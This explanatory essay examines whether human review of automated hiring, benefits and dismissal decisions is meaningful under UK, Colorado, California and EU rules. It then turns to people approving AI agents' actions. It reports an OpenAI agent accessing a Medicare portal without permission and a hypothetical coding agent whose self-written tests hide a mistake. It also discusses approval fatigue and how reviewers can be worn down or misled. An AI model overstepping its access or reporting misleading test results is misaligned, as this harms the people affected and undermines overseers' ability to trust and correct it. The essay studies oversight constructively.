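A person should review every decision, because people whose cases miss a spot check have had no review. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record the reviewer's part in it. Designing the system does not count as review. The ICO planned to settle the wording of these criteria after a consultation, so the final version may differ.

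The recruiter who approves a list in four minutes fails this test. If she instead spends 200 minutes reading the top 40 CVs and picks 20 people on their merits, those 40 applicants have had meaningful human involvement, but the software alone has rejected the other 360. The company may let the software reject them if it tells them and gives them a way to have a person review the decision. An applicant ranked 212th would benefit from this only if she read the notice and asked for a review.

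A UK company can therefore admit to automation without breaking the law, much as Finland's benefits agency does. It still has some reason not to, since it owes these safeguards only if the decision is solely automated. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. Many businesses describe their systems as "decision support" instead. The ICO infers that many systems keep some human involvement, but a company whose staff approve everything could use the same label.

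The assessment also cites a survey of businesses that use AI. In it, 84% said they checked the AI's outputs, 67% said they did so to a significant extent, and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the recruiter's employer could honestly say that it checks.

One of the ICO's own examples shows how little the draft might require in practice. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager issues a warning after reviewing the system's data. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock was wrong, the manager has no way of noticing, however carefully she reads the recorded times. The draft requires her to consider the data behind the decision but not to look for anything else.

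The draft is also unclear about fixed rules. It suggests that software makes no decision when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, as when a business accepts some payment cards and rejects others. A benefits agency could reason the same way about an income limit and say that the person who defined "income" decided the late-wages claim. But the draft also says that designing a system is not meaningful involvement, so the claimant would have neither an automated decision nor a human one. The draft's example of an automated benefit decision does not settle the question, because it involves profiling. The question is important because Robodebt and MiDAS both applied fixed rules.

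### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further than the UK in making employers prove that a review was real. Its legislature passed a law on automated decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the first law had taken effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It applies to software that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning that the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. So the law can cover software even if a person makes the final choice.

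The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes their central provision. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. An employer who disagrees has to produce evidence about the person who decided. It can show that she:

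- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out her own review
- had the expertise to understand what she was reviewing.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts in its favour.

In one hiring example in the rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. If she hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut it. This second case is like that of the recruiter with the accounts clerks.

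Business groups opposed the presumption while the state was drafting it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that the state asked the public to choose between two tests in its August draft. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says both tests presumed influence only if the outcome was consistent with the software's output. The October draft kept that condition.

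Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confused correlation with causation, because it would apply even when a trained reviewer had independent grounds for agreeing with the software. Crenshaw added that employers would have less reason to pay for human review if it did not protect them.

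A recruiter's agreement with the score does not prove that it influenced her, but a presumption only decides who must bring the evidence, and the employer knows what its recruiter read while the applicant does not. A recruiter who has spent five minutes on a CV can record her reasons in one more minute. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, no longer depends on agreement, but the Chamber may like it even less, because it now applies if the recruiter has merely seen the score.

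If disagreement with the software counted as evidence of review, a company could manufacture it by having its recruiter swap the 20th and 21st names on each list. Her decisions would then regularly differ from the ranking, even if she never opened a CV. The swaps would not prove that she had reviewed anything else or had time to, so an attentive investigator should give them little weight. A recruiter who has good reasons to agree with the software loses nothing by agreeing if the company can prove the other elements of real review.

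### What an applicant gets in Colorado

An employer that cannot rebut the presumption may still use the software, but it must send each rejected applicant a disclosure explaining what part the software played within 30 days. Applicants can also ask to correct factual errors in the data. The woman who came 212th could ask to correct a record that wrongly listed her as unemployed, but the law does not let her demand a different score.

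She can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist in the review. According to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), the reviewer needs training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not default to the software's output.

However, the law grants this review only if it is "commercially reasonable". At half an hour per review, the company would need ten hours of a trained person's time if 20 of the 380 rejected applicants asked, and 190 hours if all of them did. It would probably say that 190 hours was too much. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* suggests that employers may sometimes have a reasonable argument of this kind.

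A more basic weakness is that the employer applies the presumption to itself. If it believes its recruiter's review was real, it will conclude that the law does not cover the software and send no disclosure. The applicant then cannot find out that there was a score. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so nobody tests the employer's evidence unless his office investigates. An employer also has 60 days to correct a violation.

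A company could also change the software to summarise CVs instead of ranking them. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly excludes tools that organise information for human review without producing a score, recommendation or similar inference. The change might improve the decision, since the recruiter would have to compare the applicants herself. But a summary that left out the two years of caring, or called them a gap, could harm the applicant as much as a low score.

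Enforcement has not started and may not start soon. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, xAI has 28 days after final rules are adopted, including rules for any replacement law, to ask for an injunction, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also protects companies from later penalties for violations during the suspension.

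The order names the 2024 law, as the Denver Gazette reported, but Staney treats enforcement of the replacement law as suspended too. Staney also wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final. If so, xAI's 28 days may not have begun. Employers will therefore probably have to comply from January without knowing whether or when anyone will enforce the law.

### California's two tests

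California has separate rules for hiring and firing. The hiring rules are part of the state's privacy regulations and take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover software only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

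As with Article 22, adding a person who meets the test takes the decision outside the rules. The recruiter who took four minutes would not meet it, because she analysed only the list. Her employer would therefore have to tell applicants about the software before using it, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who could overturn the result. But an employer need not offer either one if the software only assesses whether applicants can do the job, works, and does not unlawfully discriminate. A company that believes its ranking software meets these conditions could admit that nobody reviewed the rejections and still owe applicants little more than information. Most small businesses are exempt from all of these rules.

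Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the law on firing, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers only discipline and dismissal, so it will not help the woman who came 212th. According to SmarterArticles, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to punish or fire someone. If it relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as work samples, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If that person cannot, or finds the output wrong or misleading, the employer may not use it.

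Amazon's warehouses show what difference this could make. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon told a federal agency that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon later said supervisors could override the system. The company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in just over a year.

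SB 947 would require a supervisor to find support for the output before anyone acted on it, so the ability to override would not be enough. Suppose the system reports that a worker's scanner was idle for 40 minutes. A supervisor who checks the scanner's log will find the same 40 minutes, but one who asks the worker's colleagues may learn that the scanner had broken. The law's value will depend on whether regulators accept the log as corroboration. The human resources manager in the ICO's example, who looked only at data from the clock, would have the same problem.

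Employers can also avoid the duty by deciding that they did not rely "primarily" on the software. Workers are notified about the system only if their employer did rely primarily on it, so those whose employer decides otherwise may never learn of it. Workers cannot sue, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation. If each wrongful dismissal counted as one violation, a company would pay at most $150,000 for 300 of them.

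### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of whether the decision is solely or primarily automated, so a company cannot take it outside the rules by adding a recruiter. Article 14 requires the supplier to design such software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

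Article 14 also names automation bias, which few laws do. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the software. A separate article requires the company using the software to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act's original text applied these duties to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A duty to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little, since doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still followed its wrong advice. A supplier could put a warning about over-reliance above the ranked list, and the recruiter could read it every morning and still spend four minutes on the list.

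Article 14 could do more through the design of the software. The supplier might hide the scores until the recruiter has recorded her own view of a CV, or show her that the software treated two years as unemployment. The article does not specifically require either feature, so much will depend on the technical standards suppliers follow and how strictly regulators interpret "effectively".

### What better paperwork could achieve

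Suppose the company changes its records but not how it hires. It sends the recruiter on a half-day course and adds "authority to depart from the ranking" to her job description. She must now tick a box on a form to confirm that she considered other relevant information, and the software briefly opens each CV so that the log shows a visit. She still approves the top 20. None of these rules permits this, but an investigator would notice it more easily under some than under others.

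| Rule | What someone has to show | How far the new paperwork might get the company |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The company that claims human review has to support the claim, as Uber had to | Some way, unless a court wants examples or looks at how strongly decisions follow the score |
| UK safeguards (draft guidance) | The company records a person's part in every decision | Quite far, because the record covers most of the criteria |
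| Colorado | The employer has to rebut a presumption with evidence of time, expertise, authority and other information | Less far, because an investigator can check the claimed time |
| California, hiring | The business shows that someone understood the output, analysed it with other information and could change the result | Furthest of the tests for individual decisions |
| California, SB 947 | The employer shows that a person corroborated the output | Does not apply to hiring; in a dismissal, it would need supporting material |
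| AI Act, Article 14 | The supplier shows that people can oversee the software effectively | Far, because the article mainly concerns design and not what happened to one CV |

California's hiring test is the easiest to meet on paper. A certificate is evidence that the recruiter understands the output, her job description gives her authority, and the log is some evidence that she analysed the CVs. A company could also satisfy Article 14 with well-designed software and a qualified overseer who does nothing, though it would still have to comply with Article 22.

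Compliance with Colorado's requirement of reasonable time is harder to fake, because an investigator can compare the claimed time with other records. If the company says that its recruiter spent five minutes on each CV, her calendar, her payslip and the other jobs she filled that week would show whether she had 33 hours to spare. Colorado employers must keep their compliance records for at least three years, so the attorney general should have records to check. But 33 recorded hours would not prove that she used her own judgment.

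The Amsterdam court wanted evidence that is even harder to invent. If Uber had claimed that its risk team phoned a driver before closing his account, the driver could have said whether it did. An employer that had to contact applicants about doubtful gaps in their CVs would create similar evidence, whereas applicants cannot contradict forms and logs that stay inside the company. The recruiter would also get information that the software did not have.

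None of the tests depends on how many of the software's mistakes the recruiter catches, which is close to what Green wanted agencies to prove before they relied on a reviewer. A regulator could measure this by planting ten CVs among the 400, from well-qualified people whom the software ranks low because it misreads a career break. Whatever she writes on her form, a recruiter who only approves the top 20 will find none of them.

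## What a person answers for when approving an AI agent's actions

The recruiter with 400 applicants had one list to approve. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon, or may approve only a goal and see the result hours later. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or buying things. It chooses its own steps, so the supervisor does not know in advance which actions will need approval.

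### One software change and 43 approvals

Suppose a manager at the benefits agency wants to fix the problem of late wages by having the software average income over two months, and a developer gives the job to a coding agent. The agent proposes to average each month's income with the previous month's and compare the result with the €1,400 limit. For the claimant whose employer paid late, this gives €1,150 in March, so she gets her benefit. In April, however, the software averages March's double payment of €2,300 with her usual €1,150. The result is €1,725, which is over the limit, so the software wrongly refuses her in April instead of March.

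The agent asks the developer for approval 43 times before the rule goes live.

| What she approves | What she sees | Could she find the April mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan (once) | A sentence about averaging and a list of files | Yes, if she tries the rule on a few months of wages |
| Individual actions (40 times) | A command to read a file, change a line or run a test | Hardly, because each looks harmless by itself |
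| The finished code (once) | 60 changed lines and a report that every test passed | Yes, if she notices that no test goes beyond March |
| The release (once) | A button | Only if she has already found it |

Only two of the 43 approvals gave her a fair chance to find the mistake, though a log with her name on all of them would look like close supervision. The 40 small approvals let her stop commands that are recognisably dangerous on their own. If one would delete the claims database, she could see that from the command itself, and it would be reasonable to hold her responsible for approving it.

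The developer might instead hand over the goal and wait. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a common arrangement in which the person stays nearby but relies mostly on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may cover only February and March, the months in the request. Its report that every test passed would then be true even though the rule was wrong. The developer would answer for releasing a rule she had not tried out, but hardly for commands she never saw. The manager is also partly responsible, because "average over two months" did not specify which two.

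### How often people approve

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they get from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the requests are probably for routine commands, so a high rate is not alarming by itself. The same users push back more on the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them, and the plan is where the developer could have found the April mistake.

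People who get many requests may stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem called approval fatigue. An approval rate can't show whether this is happening, just as an override rate can't show whether a reviewer is idle. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants on a coding task. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run.

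Only 143 participants, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall may have occurred because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The participants were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk.

Anthropic compared the participants with "auto mode", in which software checks each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The participants stopped only six of the commands it allowed, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the total to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point. These figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many safe ones auto mode would also block. A check that blocked many safe commands would be less useful.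 Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for many subscribers.

Anthropic examined sessions from normal use that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

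In auto mode, a machine approves the agent's actions. If it lets a harmful command through, the user has approved only the task, while Anthropic designed the check and made it the default. But Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The user is then responsible again for the most dangerous work. She may well be more careful than a paid tester, but the experiment gives no reason to assume she will catch most mistakes.

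### Whether experience makes reviewers careless

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Across 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. They also asked for changes half as often and left 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

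Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience because they had stopped looking closely, or because they had learned what the agents did well. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This suggests less careful review, but good code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved. Reviewers could still have learned, correctly, when to trust the agents, and the study has no measure of code quality that would separate habit from justified trust. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the same link with experience, but it drew on the same collection of reviews, so it adds little independent support.

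Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of experienced users. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. In the terms used earlier, these users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

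That could be a sensible use of attention if people learn as little from most small approvals as the developer did from those 40. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In about 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On Anthropic's wider platform, people were involved in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so people were less involved where a mistake might be harder to see.

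Anthropic concludes that laws should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. An employer could say that anyone with a stop button can intervene. Most of the data also comes from software development, where people can test a result before they release it, whereas the agency cannot test a refusal letter after posting it.

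### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. Testing cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. That person needs to stay alert, follow the plan and understand the underlying task. But she gets less practice at the task because the agent now does it, and she falls back on shortcuts because the agent produces more material than she can read. They call this "oversight degrades the overseer", and it is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents. A further complication is that the overseer is usually also the user, so the developer who has to decide whether to stop the agent also wants the job finished.

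Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption would let the April mistake through. They also cite research linking extended use of automation to weaker critical thinking, and early brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

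Much of this research is about people who use AI to do their work rather than supervise it. The essay writers were in this group, and a change in their brain connectivity during one task does not show a lasting loss of skill. The evidence that attention fades is stronger, since the participants in Anthropic's experiment mostly missed a plainly dangerous command. Nobody has yet followed people who supervise agents for long enough to show that they become worse at the underlying work.

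Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may favour such summaries, which would make the next agent harder to supervise. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not something they have observed.

They answer three objections:

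- **People will adapt**, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these help, but people need attention and skill to use them, and no screen design stops someone from getting tired.
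- **Better-aligned AI will not need supervision.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences works only if people can recognise good behaviour.

The first reply is the least convincing, because Anthropic's data on interruptions suggests that some users are adapting. The third is compatible with the more modest position that an automated check can do part of the job better than a tired person. Mitchell and colleagues accept such checks as a supplement to human review.

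They want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks, plant known errors and have people regularly do the work without AI. The World Economic Forum also recommends regular practice without AI, and compares it to pilots flying without the autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers' attention is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use it against them. If the benefits agency knows about approval fatigue and still sends its developer hundreds of requests a day, it has a weak case for blaming her when she misses one.

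### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
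| 19 June | The agent entered the portal and retrieved non-public data | Nobody, on the published record |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the incident during a review of past runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems | Nobody at the agency that day |
| 11 September | Staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox | Security staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
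| 14–15 September | Staff investigated and confirmed the weakness | Technology executives at the agency |
| About 19 September | The news reached the centre of government | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the United Nations | The public |

The agent's task was to research medical spending. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agent was an internal model in training, without the safeguards on its public products.

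This account includes no reviewer who approved the break-in, and the task itself was harmless, so responsibility for the breach has to rest on OpenAI's decision to let an agent with fewer safeguards reach other people's websites. The company may not have foreseen this intrusion, but it could have foreseen that such an agent might go where it had no permission to go. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, notes that people had been warning of incidents like this months earlier.

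Responsibility for the delay is much clearer. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach by 12 August, and the company took another 29 days to email a public inbox. It had knowledge and control, so there is no responsibility gap here. Albanese complained about the wait (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said that it should have handled its response better (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered to Australian lawmakers on 6 October and conceded that the company had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

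OpenAI also said it would "take accountability" partly by helping Australia work out how companies should disclose such incidents. That may be useful, but Kwon's appearance in parliament came closer to accountability.

The government was also slow, though by days rather than months. The review called OpenAI's timing and method of disclosure inadequate, but it also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks rather than an incident like this. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

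On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). They include considering a duty to report AI safety incidents within a set time and considering options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

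### Who should answer for an agent

British organisations already have duties when their agents handle personal data. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a document of 8 October in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sets out how it thinks existing law applies to agents. In the ICO's view, a company cannot excuse poor compliance or misuse of data by saying that the agent acted autonomously. The document is not binding, and the ICO is still gathering evidence on questions such as which organisation counts as the "controller", the one legally responsible for how personal data is used. The ICO's answers will inform a statutory code.

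**Fewer but more substantial approvals** would make it fairer to hold the reviewer responsible. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent work within fixed limits and submit each logical unit of work for review once it is complete. The benefits developer would approve the plan and the finished code, and would have time to try the rule on several months of wages. An automated check would look for destructive commands. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do use such opportunities. But this would not help when an action never reaches a reviewer, as in the Medicare case.

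**A named owner for each agent** would cover some of those actions. The owner would set the agent's limits, have its logs examined and report what went wrong. Finland's benefits agency similarly names the official who authorised its automatic refusals. An owner with a duty to report might have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay. She could not have read every log, since the company's review covered billions of runs, and without the power to shut an agent down she would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for actions she could not stop. Mitchell and colleagues would also bar anyone who benefits from the approval from overseeing the agent, which rules out a manager with a deadline to meet.

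**A company can be liable** even if no one person in it knew enough. A failure-to-prevent offence typically makes an organisation guilty if it did not take reasonable precautions, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone intended the harm. It is harder to decide whether liability should fall on the deployer, which puts the agent to work, or the developer, which built it. The deployer decides what the agent may access and knows the local consequences, while the developer sees how the agent behaves for many customers and can change it. The Medicare case is easier than most because OpenAI was both.

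Liability could also worsen approval fatigue. If a court treated the user's approval as a complete defence for the developer, developers would have a reason to ask for more approvals. A better rule would count an approval only if the person could have recognised the harm from what she saw. By that test, the developer of the coding agent should answer for a destructive command that the agent disguised as routine maintenance. The benefits agency should answer for the April refusals, because the plan stated the rule accurately and nobody at the agency tested it on a claimant's wages.
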